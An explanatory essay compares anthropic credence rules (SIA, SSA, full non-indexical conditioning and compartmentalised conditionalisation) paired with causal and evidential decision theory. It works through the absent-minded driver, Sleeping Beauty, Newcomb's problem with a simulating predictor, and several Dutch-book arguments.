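Both acts are worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Continuing with probability 2/3 is also the only ratifiable policy, because a driver who expected to continue with a probability below 2/3 would have a reason to continue, and one who expected to continue with a probability above 2/3 would have a reason to exit.

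Halfing doesn't have this property. It keeps the probabilities of the different trips and divides each trip's probability equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. The credence in the first exit is then 2/3, which makes exiting worth 4/3 and continuing worth 5/3, so a causal reasoner with these credences would abandon the best plan.

The example became known as a paradox because Piccione and Rubinstein first analysed it differently. They supposed that a driver who reconsiders at an exit chooses a new probability of continuing, both at that exit and at any later one. With credence 3/5 in being at the first exit, the driver would prefer to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan the driver would not revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

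SIA already gives extra credence to trips with two decisions. If the driver also evaluates each act as though it settled both decisions, the second exit is counted twice and those trips get too much weight. A causal reasoner avoids this mistake by evaluating a change at one exit while holding the decision at the other fixed.

Not everyone accepts that the driver should reason this way. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reviewed the responses to their work in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that a driver at one exit controls only what happens there, because an absent-minded driver can coordinate the two decisions only before setting out. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein found these assumptions plausible but not necessary. They asked why a driver should think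 a change of mind now is no evidence about what he or she will do in identical circumstances later.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a causal reasoner takes both boxes while granting that its choice is evidence about the prediction. It can likewise grant that the driver's choice is evidence about the driver's other decision, without letting that evidence affect what it chooses. The objection is therefore to causal decision theory, and gives someone who accepts that theory no reason to pair it with a different anthropic principle.

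It is still puzzling that the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at an exit, although reaching an exit was certain. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, whose paper Piccione and Rubinstein also discuss, noted that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip while in the bar but would refuse to give up the trip for that sum at an exit.

Refusing is the right policy if the offer is open at both exits, even though the SIA credences look defective here. A driver who sometimes accepted would lose nothing by accepting at the first exit, where the rest of the trip is worth 4/3. But the rest of the trip is worth 2 at the second exit, and a driver who can't tell the exits apart can't accept only at the first. The higher valuation from the SIA credences leads the driver to refuse an offer that would sometimes come at the second exit.

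### The conditions for the theorem

The theorem requires every copy to follow exactly the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability 0.9, each simulation must do the same. Many predictors and twins would resemble the agent only roughly, and extending the result to them requires a different way of setting credences, which a later section describes.

The copies must also randomise independently. The driver's best plan works because the driver can continue at one exit and leave at the next. If a single coin toss in the bar settled both decisions, or if the driver couldn't randomise at all, the driver could never get home, and the best plan would be to continue at both exits for a payoff of 1. That plan wouldn't be ratifiable, because a driver following it would have credence 1/2 in each exit and expect 0.5 × 4 = 2 from leaving, more than the 1 from continuing. Always exiting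 isn't ratifiable either, because a driver who expected to do so would know that this was the first exit, and that continuing now and leaving at the next would yield 4.

This condition can fail for agents that are computer programs. Two runs of a program that start from the same random seed produce the same "random" choices, so a simulation of the agent might always make the same choice as the original. With the predictor that is right three times in four, this makes no difference, because the best plan is either to take one box for certain or to take both for certain (except at K = qM, where all plans do equally well). It can matter with a predictor that holds a majority vote, because the best plan is then to randomize.

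Finally, the expected number of choices must be finite. SIA divides by this number, so the credences are undefined if it is infinite. The expected number can be infinite even if the predictor always stops eventually. For example, the predictor might run two simulations with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds one to the expected number, so the total is infinite. Cooper and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a fixed, finite set of situations from which the problem is certain to end whatever the agents do.

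### When the causal reasoner is sure to choose well

The theorem guarantees that a causal reasoner with SIA can follow the best plan without regret, but not that it will find that plan. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, identifies a class of problems, which he calls additive games, where it always finds the plan. In these games, the agent's acts don't affect how many times it will wake or what it will see when it does, and the amount each act adds to the total payoff doesn't depend on what the agent does on other occasions. In any such game, a causal reasoner with SIA that chooses the best act each time it wakes gets the highest possible expected total.

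In an additive game, the agent never has to guess what its other selves are doing. The expected total is the sum of the contributions from each waking, weighted by the probability of the coin outcome that leads to it. SIA gives each waking credence in proportion to that same probability, so the act with the highest causal value also adds the most to the expected total.

Conitzer uses a version of Sleeping Beauty to show that halfing can fail in such a game. At each waking, Beauty chooses Left or Right. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. Before the coin is tossed, the expected payoff is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 for always choosing Left and 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2 for always choosing Right, because Beauty wakes and is paid twice on tails. With SIA, she values Left at 1/3 × 3 = 1 and Right at 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.33 when she wakes, and correctly chooses Right. A causal reasoner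 who gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, and chooses Left.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown how the same error leads Beauty to accept a losing bet. At each waking, she is offered a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. With a credence of one half, she expects to gain five cents and accepts every time. But on tails she loses twice, so she loses an average of 45 cents per experiment. With SIA, she expects to lose 30 cents per waking and refuses. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein said they had no firm view about which way of assigning credences was right.

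Another example in Conitzer's paper, which he credits to an anonymous reviewer, shows that SIA and causal reasoning each need the other. The payoff for Left on heads rises from 3 to 5, so always choosing Left is now the better plan, worth 2.5 against 2. A causal reasoner with SIA values Left at 5/3 and Right at 4/3 and chooses Left. An evidential reasoner with the same credences treats choosing Right now as evidence that it chooses Right at both tails wakings. It therefore counts the second waking twice, like the driver who chooses for both exits at once, and picks the worse act because it values Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3.

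The game with the predictor that is right three times in four is also additive. The simulated agent's act adds either M or nothing, the real agent's act adds either K or nothing, and the coin alone determines whether there is a simulation. A causal reasoner with SIA could therefore work out the right choice without first asking what its other self would do. The driver's problem is not additive, because exiting at the first exit means never reaching the second. A majority vote among simulations is not additive either, because the effect of one vote depends on the others.

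Conitzer doesn't think his result settles what Beauty should believe. Someone who wrongly believes that a roulette wheel lands on red two times in three may bet on red and win, but winning doesn't make the belief correct. He also describes a non-additive game in which a causal reasoner earns more if it mistakes a 99% chance of heads for a 99% chance of tails. Earning more is therefore generally poor evidence that a credence is correct.

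This caution has less force against the narrower claim that SIA is the principle a causal reasoner needs to cooperate with a predictor that might be simulating it. That claim is about which credences make the best advance plan acceptable to a causal reasoner, and the theorem answers that question directly for exact copies. A halfer can still reply, as Conitzer suggests, that once Beauty is awake she should maximise her expected payoff by her current beliefs and ignore what looked best in advance. A causal reasoner that follows this advice can keep its credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, but it then expects $650 from the predictor when $750 was available.

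## The case for the self-sampling assumption

Defenders of SSA hold that a causal reasoner should keep its credence of 1/4 in being the simulation even if it earns less as a result, because credences should depend on the evidence, not the prizes. They argue that the agent learns nothing about the predictor's coin from facing the boxes, and that SIA leads to absurd confidence about questions nobody has investigated.

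### What an agent learns by facing the boxes

David Lewis's 2001 argument that Sleeping Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking also applies to Newcomb's problem, because the real agent is certain to face the boxes whichever way the coin lands. By Bayes' theorem:

P(tails, given that the agent faces the boxes) = [P(facing the boxes, given tails) × P(tails)] ÷ P(facing the boxes) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ 1 = 1/2

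Tails keeps its probability of 1/2, and the agent divides this equally between being the simulation and being real.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses the same formula against SIA. To lower the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, Beauty would have to multiply it by 2/3, as if heads might have prevented her from waking. Zhang also rejects the argument from long-run frequencies. If a game pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, but nobody concludes that heads has a probability of 1/3.

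Berry Groisman, whose work Zhang discusses, thinks the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose an experimenter puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. The experimenter adds a green ball after half of the tosses, but a ball drawn from the box later is green only a third of the time. Groisman compares waking up to drawing a ball, while Zhang compares it to putting one in. In the predictor's case, tails comes up in half of the rounds, but two thirds of the agents at the boxes are in tails rounds. Being one of those agents seems closer to drawing a ball.

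Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reports that most published positions favour a credence of 1/3 in heads, and attacks Lewis's premise. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming she has no evidence about the coin, so she gives heads 1/2. Part of that 1/2 is her credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, in which case nobody will wake her. Being woken rules this out, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she thought all four combinations of day and coin equally likely while dreaming, it falls to 1/3.

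We can adapt this argument to the predictor. Suppose it always starts up a copy of the agent, but on heads switches the copy off before showing it any boxes. An agent that has just started up assigns credence 1/4 to each of the four combinations of heads or tails and real or copy. Seeing the boxes rules out being the copy on heads, so the other three possibilities get 1/3 each, as under SIA. A halfer can answer that the original predictor starts no copy on heads, just as Lewis's Beauty may have no dreams. But then the agent's credence on seeing the boxes would depend on whether a copy that never saw them had briefly existed, which is hard to justify.

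### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he and Ćirković retell in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. Both describe a finite universe, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. Nothing else favours either theory, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the more populous theory is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

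SIA implies this because it multiplies each theory's probability by the number of observers the theory predicts. SSA leaves the two theories equally likely until somebody does the experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković consider the story close to a refutation of SIA.

Ken Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely, but suggested that they should start out with different probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises to return ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, so they must think the chance of payment is below 10%. They would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million dollars, so they must then think the chance is below one in ten million. Perhaps a theory should likewise seem less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the boost from SIA.

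Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They also change the story so that the two theories agree about the universe's size and differ only in how densely observers populate it. The philosopher accepts a bet that wins $1,000 if the denser theory is right and loses $10,000 if it is wrong. The experiment goes against the denser theory, but the philosopher remains almost certain of it and accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment.

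The bet looks foolish partly because we hear only about a universe where the philosopher is wrong. If there were many universes, half of them dense, and philosophers in all of them accepted the bet, nearly all the philosophers would win, because nearly all would live in dense universes. But in the other half of the universes, every philosopher would lose. These are again Groisman's two ways of counting. The story therefore doesn't show that the philosopher has miscounted, though a defender of SIA still has to accept near-certainty about physics without an experiment.

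Halfers can end up extremely confident too. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* makes this point with a version of Sleeping Beauty that has many more wakings. If tails meant a million wakings, for example, SIA would make Beauty almost certain of tails when she woke, and return her to even odds if she learned that this was the first waking. Lewis's halfer would start at even odds and become almost certain of heads after learning the same thing.

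A halfer can avoid this by narrowing the reference class with each new piece of evidence, so that it contains only agents with exactly the same evidence. Beauty's credence in heads then stays at 1/2 when she learns that this is her first waking. This minimal-class version of SSA is known as double halfing. Its drawback is that Beauty no longer updates by the ordinary rule of conditional probability.

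SSA with a wide reference class also leads to the Doomsday argument, the main subject of Bostrom and Ćirković's paper. They estimate that a present-day person is roughly the 70 billionth human to be born. With all humans who will ever live as the reference class, that position is a thousand times more likely if there will be 200 billion humans in total than if there will be 200 trillion. Learning one's position should therefore make early extinction seem much more likely. SIA cancels this shift exactly. Bostrom and Ćirković reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument, and allow the reference class to vary with an observer's situation.

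### SSA with causal choice

If the predictor simulates the agent with probability q, SSA gives the agent a credence of q ÷ 2 that it is the simulation. A causal reasoner with this credence takes one box only if K/M is below q ÷ (2 − q), but one-boxing is the best advance plan whenever K/M is below q. For the predictor that is right three times in four (q = 1/2), the reasoner stops one-boxing at K/M = 1/3 instead of 1/2. With M at $1,000 and K at $400, it calculates the gain from one-boxing as 1/4 × $1,000 − 3/4 × $400 = −$50 and wrongly takes both boxes. The two thresholds are equal only when q is 0 or 1. For every value in between, SSA's threshold is too low, so the reasoner's only error is to take both boxes when it should take one.

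SSA seems to serve a causal reasoner better in other problems. Conitzer discusses one by James Shaw, in which Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, she receives $200 if she pressed Right every day, or if she pressed Left on Monday and Right at least once later. Otherwise she receives $100. Always pressing Left earns $250 on average, and always pressing Right earns $200.

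With SIA, Beauty gives each of the five possible wakings a credence of 1/5. Pressing Right then looks better by $20, whether she expects to press Left or Right on all the other days. With SSA, pressing Left looks better by $62.50 in both cases, so the halfer chooses correctly.

Shaw doesn't allow Beauty to randomise, but the theorem that supports SIA requires that she can. If she can randomise, her best plan is to press Right about 9% of the time, for an expected payoff of about $252. Under SIA she has no causal reason to depart from that plan, while under SSA she should always press Left. But always pressing Right is also ratifiable under SIA, so she might still end up with $200. Conitzer attributes Shaw's result to the difficulty of coordinating with one's other selves, and doesn't think it shows that the SIA credences are wrong.

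### SSA with evidential choice

An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence of what every copy does. If it takes one box, the real agent forgoes K on heads, and on tails gains M but forgoes K. It makes no difference whether the reasoner is the real agent or the simulation, because either way it expects both to act alike. With SSA, the evidential gain from one-boxing is

1/2 × (−K) + 1/2 × (M − K) = M/2 − K

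This equals the gain from planning to one-box in advance. An evidential reasoner would calculate the same gain from the predictor's 75% accuracy, without considering simulations. With SIA, the credence in tails is 2/3, and the gain becomes (2/3) × M − K. The reasoner then takes one box whenever K is below about $667, although one-boxing is the best plan only when K is below $500.

The table compares the four pairings, with M set at $1,000. Each entry shows how much the reasoner expects to gain by taking one box instead of two, and which choice it then makes.

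| | K = $400 | K = $600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best advance plan | +$100: one box | −$100: two boxes |
| CDT with SIA | +$67: one box | −$67: two boxes |
| CDT with SSA | −$50: two boxes | −$200: two boxes |
| EDT with SSA | +$100: one box | −$100: two boxes |
| EDT with SIA | +$267: one box | +$67: one box |

CDT with SSA gets the first problem wrong, and EDT with SIA gets the second wrong. To match the best plan, a reasoner has to count the extra agent in the tails world exactly once. A causal reasoner with SIA counts it by giving tails more credence, and an evidential reasoner with SSA counts it by assuming that the other agent acts the same way. An evidential reasoner with SIA does both, so it counts the agent twice, while a causal reasoner with SSA does neither and doesn't count it at all.

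The agreement between EDT and SSA holds well beyond this predictor. Take any complete way the problem could unfold, with probability P and payoff U, and suppose that n agents in it have the reasoner's present evidence. Minimal-class SSA gives each of them a share of credence proportional to P ÷ n. The evidential reasoner assumes that all n act alike, so it expects the same payoff U from each position. The total is proportional to

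n × (P ÷ n) × U = P × U

This is what that course of events contributes to the advance payoff. To make the credences add up to one, the reasoner divides by the probability that anyone ever has this evidence. Nothing the reasoner does after getting the evidence can change that probability, so the division doesn't affect how it ranks its options. It therefore ranks them as an advance planner would, provided that its choice isn't evidence of what it does when it has different evidence.

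Every best advance plan satisfies the solution concept that Tewolde and colleagues build from EDT and double halfing. If all the copies have the same evidence, this pairing guarantees more than CDT with SIA, because the reasoner compares whole policies and picks the best one. The absent-minded driver would choose to continue with probability 2/3 and would value the trip at 4/3 both in the bar and at an exit, whereas under SIA the value rises to 1.6 at an exit. However, Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding a policy that satisfies this concept is NP-hard, just as finding the best plan is.

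### Bets that lose either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have used Dutch books to argue about Sleeping Beauty, and the results match the table above. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers, and Rachael Briggs devised another in 2010 against evidential reasoners who accept SIA.

| | Heads | Tails |
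| --- | --- | --- |
| Hitchcock: bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock: bet at each waking | +10 | −10 |
| Hitchcock: total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs: bet on Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs: bet at each waking | −20 | +5 |
| Briggs: total | −5 | −5 |

In both cases the Sunday bet is fair, and a tiny bonus on each bet gives Beauty a reason to accept. A causal halfer accepts Hitchcock's second bet because she values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 before the bonus. An evidential halfer expects to lose twice on tails, so she values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and refuses. An evidential reasoner with SIA accepts Briggs's second bet, which she values at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0 before the bonus. A causal reasoner with SIA refuses it because she expects to lose about 3.33.

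The general pattern depends on how often each reasoner counts the wakings. Let X(w) be what a bet pays per waking in world w, and N(w) the number of wakings there. The four pairings accept the bet when the following sums are positive:

- CDT with SSA: the sum over worlds of P(w) × X(w)
- CDT with SIA, and EDT with SSA: the sum over worlds of P(w) × N(w) × X(w)
- EDT with SIA: the sum over worlds of P(w) × N(w)² × X(w)

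Briggs proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent that bets by the middle rule.

Zhang accepts that a causal halfer would take Hitchcock's bets, and concludes that Beauty should be an evidential reasoner. One reason Zhang gives is that causal decision theory applies when the relevant facts lie in the past, while on Monday Beauty has yet to make her Tuesday choice. But the theory is about what an act causes, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from affecting Tuesday's. Zhang adds that a causal Beauty who knew about the bets in advance could refuse to join the experiment. That would save her money, but Zhang is still conceding that she would lose money if she joined.

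*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* grants that an evidential halfer would decline a similar bet, but argues that Beauty should choose by what her acts cause, not by what they are evidence for. The success of SSA with evidential choice therefore does not help someone committed to causal choice.

### Copies that can tell themselves apart

Even the evidential halfer is safe from Dutch books only if Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, which Briggs's proof assumes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a case where her information differs. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

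Before the experiment, Beauty can take a bet that gains 22 if the second coin lands grey and loses 20 if it lands opposite. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take another bet that loses 24 on grey and gains 9 on opposite. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 either way: 22 − 24 on grey and −20 + 9 + 9 on opposite.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders both give each possibility 1/3, so their credence in opposite is 2/3. A causal reasoner values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner assumes that she would choose the same way in a black room, values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts.

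Conitzer argues that halfing and evidential choice each involve a mistake, and that the mistakes cancel only if every similar situation is also indistinguishable. Here the white and black rooms are similar enough for a choice in one to be evidence of the choice in the other, but Beauty can tell them apart, so halfers make no mistake in their credences that could offset the mistake in evidential choice. She could avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that a brain scan might have shown her that colour plays no part in her decisions.

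The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose K is $600 and the predictor paints the real agent's room white or black at random, and gives any simulation a room of the other colour. An agent in a white room could be real on heads, real on tails or simulated on tails. SIA and minimal-class SSA both give each possibility 1/3, because at most one agent in any world sees white. An evidential reasoner that expects its counterpart to make the same choice calculates that one-boxing gains $67, although two-boxing is the better plan. A causal reasoner using either principle correctly takes both boxes.

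The paint also changes what a causal halfer does at K = $400. Its credence in being the simulation rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so it now takes one box. Briggs counted this sensitivity to irrelevant details against halfing. Putting agents who see either colour in one reference class would remove the sensitivity and correct the evidential reasoner's choice. But it wouldn't protect her from Conitzer's bets, because the class would also include the grey wakings, which would keep the credences there at 1/3. Conitzer notes that leaving out only the grey wakings might work but would be hard to justify without looking at the bets.

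### Whether bets can settle beliefs

SIA and SSA can each be paired with a decision theory that avoids the standard Dutch books, so those bets give no reason to prefer one principle over the other. They only show which principle to pair with a decision theory someone has already chosen. A halfer persuaded by the presumptuous philosopher objection to SIA can therefore accept every calculation above and still believe that the chance of being the simulation is 1/4.

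This reply does weaken the usual link between belief and betting. As Frank Arntzenius pointed out, an evidential Beauty who gives heads 1/2 should still refuse to bet on it at even odds. *Bayesian Beauty* observes that this challenges the common idea that a credence is the odds at which someone would bet. But SIA poses a problem for the standard theory too. Thirders seem to violate the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, and according to a well-known theorem that should expose them to Dutch books, yet they avoid them.

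Conitzer considers a cleaner test, in which Beauty cares only about the present moment and receives chocolate as soon as she chooses well. She has no reason to think about her other wakings, so her choices should reveal what she believes. Conitzer doubts that we would learn much more from this test than from asking for her credence directly, because a halfer and a thirder would each choose by the credence they already had.

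## The case for full non-indexical conditioning and other rules

Unlike SIA and SSA, Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) does not require an agent to treat itself as one of a group of possible observers. An agent using FNC updates on the fact that *someone* has all of its memories and experiences. It ignores indexical information, meaning information about its own place in the world, such as "today is Monday".

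FNC usually gives the same credences as SIA, except when two agents have exactly the same experiences, as an agent and its perfect simulation would. Whether a causal decision theorist who uses FNC cooperates with a predictor can therefore depend on how exact the simulation is.

### Updating without a reference class

Neal's main complaint in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* is that reference classes let value judgements influence factual beliefs. In the Doomsday argument, the chance that humanity will colonise the galaxy depends on whether the class includes other great apes, and whether it includes descendants with computers in their brains. Bostrom had compared choosing a class to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while deciding who counts as one of us expresses at most an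 ethical view.

SIA and SSA together avoid this dependence, but Neal considers both principles ad hoc. He wants to get the same results from the ordinary principle of updating on all one's evidence.

He illustrates the procedure with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You are one of them and get heads, tails, tails. How many subjects are there?

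If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there is one subject is 0.9%, and the probability that there are twenty is 6.9%. This seems wrong, because you had to get some sequence, and which one you got isn't evidence about the number of subjects. But an experiment with more subjects was more likely to recruit you, and taking this into account gives 0.5% for one subject and 9.5% for twenty.

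Neal gets these same figures without indexical information, by including the rest of what you know. Your evidence is then that some subject got heads, tails, tails, went to a school like yours, shares your taste in music and agrees with you about rice pudding. The chance that any given subject fits the whole description is tiny, so the chance that one of n subjects fits it is almost exactly n times as large. No single detail bears on the question, but together they identify you, as the word "I" does in the other calculation.

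### Sleeping Beauty, a prince and a sailor's child

Neal points out that Beauty's two wakings on tails would never be exactly alike, though philosophers usually describe them as indistinguishable. A fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate would differ slightly. The exact experiences she is having now had two chances to occur on tails and one on heads, so they are about twice as likely on tails. Her credence in heads should therefore be 1/3.

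Neal supports this answer with two further cases. In the first, a prince sleeps in the same room as Beauty and takes the same drug, but wakes on both days however the coin lands. He finds Beauty awake on one day if the coin lands heads and on both if it lands tails. So when he sees her awake, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3. Beauty has the same information and can talk to him, so she seems to have no reason to disagree.

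The second case involves no memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin. On tails, he has one child with each of two women, who live in different port cities. On heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. Suppose you are his child and know all this, but not whether you have a half-sibling. You were certain to be born on tails but had only an even chance on heads, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then find that the guidebook lists your city first, your credence in heads should return to 1/2, as Beauty's does under SIA when she learns that it is Monday.

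These cases are good evidence for 1/3, but SIA gives that answer too, and the prince's reasoning does not depend on any fly. Even if his experiences were exactly the same every time he saw Beauty awake, he could still reason that he was more likely to find her awake today if the coin had landed tails. But under FNC he would have to give heads a probability of 1/2, because someone was certain to have these experiences however the coin landed. His reasoning therefore supports SIA over FNC in the one kind of case where the two rules disagree.

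Neal replies that such exact repetition is arguably impossible, and that thought experiments which assume it are unreliable. He also applies FNC only to universes small enough that two observers with the same memories are unlikely. This restriction is necessary because in a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, someone would be certain to have any given one, so an agent using FNC could never learn anything from its observations.

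### Exact and inexact simulations

In the same paper, Neal discusses Newcomb's problem as another example of how fantastic assumptions mislead people. They grant that the predictor is almost perfect, then reason as if everything else were ordinary. His argument for one-boxing does not use FNC, which matters only when the agent is unsure whether there is a simulation.

The coin-tossing predictor of Cooper and colleagues, which is right three times in four, is such a case. There is one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails. Let e be the chance that a given copy has exactly the experiences the agent is having now, and suppose that the copies' experiences vary independently. A world with n simulations and one real agent contains these experiences with probability

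1 − (1 − e)^(n + 1)

This is e on heads, where n = 0, and 2e − e² on tails, where n = 1. Since the coin is fair:

FNC credence in tails = (2e − e²) ÷ (e + 2e − e²) = (2 − e) ÷ (3 − e)

The credence approaches 2/3 as e approaches 0, as under SIA, and is 1/2 when e is 1, as under halfing. When the copies' experiences are correlated, the formula still holds if e stands for the chance that one copy has these experiences given that the other does. For a perfect duplicate in an identical room, e is therefore 1, however unusual the experiences are.

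FNC does not determine which copy the agent is, so a causal reasoner needs a further step. The natural step is to divide the credence in tails equally between the real agent and the simulation. The reasoner then takes one box when K/M is below (2 − e) ÷ (4 − e). The table shows the results for M = $1,000.

| Chance e | Credence in tails | Credence of being simulated | Gain from one-boxing at K = $400 | One-boxes if K is below |
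| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | −$50 | $333 |
| 1/2 | 60% | 30% | +$20 | $429 |
| 1/4 | 63.6% | 31.8% | +$45 | $467 |
| Close to 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | +$67 | $500 |

At K = $400, the reasoner takes one box only if e is below 2/3. The best advance plan is to take one box whenever K is below $500, and the reasoner matches this plan for every K only in the limit as e approaches 0. Otherwise, it sometimes takes both boxes when the plan is to take one, but never takes one when the plan is to take both.

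For human beings, e would be close to 0 even with a very good simulation, because some small detail would almost always differ. FNC then recommends cooperation whenever SIA does. But a predictor can duplicate a computer program exactly. With K at $400, a duplicated program that uses causal decision theory and FNC would take both boxes, although it would have taken one if the simulation had been slightly worse, even with the same prizes and the same effects of its choice.

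In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Neal asks whether two identical runs of a program become two conscious beings if some colours in one environment differ very slightly from those in the other, and whether the answer "matter[s] for anything". The colours do matter for a causal reasoner who uses FNC, because if the predictor always gave the two copies slightly different shades, assigned at random, their experiences would never match and the reasoner would switch to one-boxing.

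The trouble comes from pairing FNC with causal choice. FNC counts the second copy only to the extent that its experiences might differ from the first copy's. An evidential reasoner can compensate by treating its choice as evidence of what everyone with exactly its experiences does. Its expected gain from one-boxing is then (M − 2K) ÷ (3 − e), which is positive whenever K is below M/2, whatever e is. But if it also treats its choice as evidence about copies that saw the fly crawl the other way, it counts them twice, as the evidential reasoner with SIA does.

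### Credences that shift predictably

Armstrong (2019), in *Anthropics*, objects that FNC is inconsistent over time. Suppose there may be either a small or a large number of identical copies of you, who never communicate, and each is about to see its own sequence of random bits. Before you see your bits, all the copies have the same experiences, so under FNC you have no reason to favour the larger number. After you see them, you should favour the larger number, because your particular sequence is more likely to have occurred somewhere if there are many copies. This is true of every sequence you might see, so you can predict now that your credence in the larger number will rise, but under FNC you cannot raise it yet.

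If the copies later forget most of the bits, several of them are likely to have the same memories again, and their credences move back towards the original value.

A single coin toss can change the agent's choice in the predictor's case. Suppose the agent is a program, its simulation is an exact duplicate, and each sees an independent coin toss just before choosing. The toss lowers e from 1 to 1/2. At K = $400, the agent would take both boxes before seeing the toss but only one box after seeing it, whichever side comes up.

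This also exposes the agent to a Dutch book. Before the toss, each copy can take a bet that gains 12.50 if the predictor's coin landed heads and loses 12.50 if it landed tails, which is fair at a credence of 1/2. After the toss, each copy can take a second bet on the predictor's coin that loses 15 on heads and gains 10 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 3/5 in tails. With a tiny bonus on each bet, a causal reasoner accepts both, and every copy loses 2.50 however the predictor's coin landed. SIA avoids this loss because its credence in tails is 2/3 both before and after the toss.

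One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that changing one's probabilities by remembering or forgetting things might be a feature of the rule, not a fault. Another said that this was just the Sleeping Beauty problem, and that the agent was answering slightly different questions before and after the toss. Someone replied that Beauty's credence changes after amnesia or duplication, whereas here neither happens between the two times. That reply seems right. Every copy takes each of the two bets above exactly once and loses money overall, so the usual dispute about how to count Beauty's bets cannot explain the loss.

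Neal's restriction to observers with different memories is a better defence of FNC. Copies that differ in many small ways have a very low e before the toss, so their credence starts close to 2/3 and barely changes. This defence works for people but not for programs that a predictor can duplicate exactly.

### Compartmentalised conditionalisation

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, defends a rule he calls compartmentalised conditionalisation. An agent first rules out every world in which nobody has its present evidence and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. It then divides each world's probability among the agents there who have that evidence, usually equally.

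The first step is the same as in FNC, and the two steps together amount to double halfing. Neal and Meacham reach different answers about Sleeping Beauty because they describe her evidence differently. Meacham treats her wakings as indistinguishable and gives heads 1/2. He accepts that the answer changes if the wakings look different. If on tails Beauty sees a black room one day and a white room the other, and on heads she sees a room of random colour, her credence in heads falls to 1/3 as soon as she opens her eyes.

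Meacham's case for his rule rests partly on a thought experiment about brains in vats. Scientists toss a fair coin. On tails, they create a number of brains every day at noon, all in the same mental state as you, and destroy half that number at midnight. On heads, they do nothing. Under Elga's approach, as Meacham reconstructs it, you become ever more certain of tails as the brains accumulate. Under Lewis's approach, you become ever more certain of heads, because destroying brains that might be you lowers your credence in tails, while creating them does not raise it. Meacham's rule keeps your credence in each outcome at 1/2 throughout, which seems sensible when all you have learned is that time has passed.

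But the rule has trouble with brains that have different experiences. If scientists in some strange world create one brain for every experience you might have in the next second, nothing you experience can rule that world out. But each new experience rules out many ordinary worlds, so you become more confident that you are in the strange one. Meacham replies that this affects only people who start with unusual beliefs about which worlds are possible.

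Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives a much simpler counterexample to the rule's first step. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Researchers toss two fair coins and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which day it is. If she sees heads, how likely is it that the two coins match?

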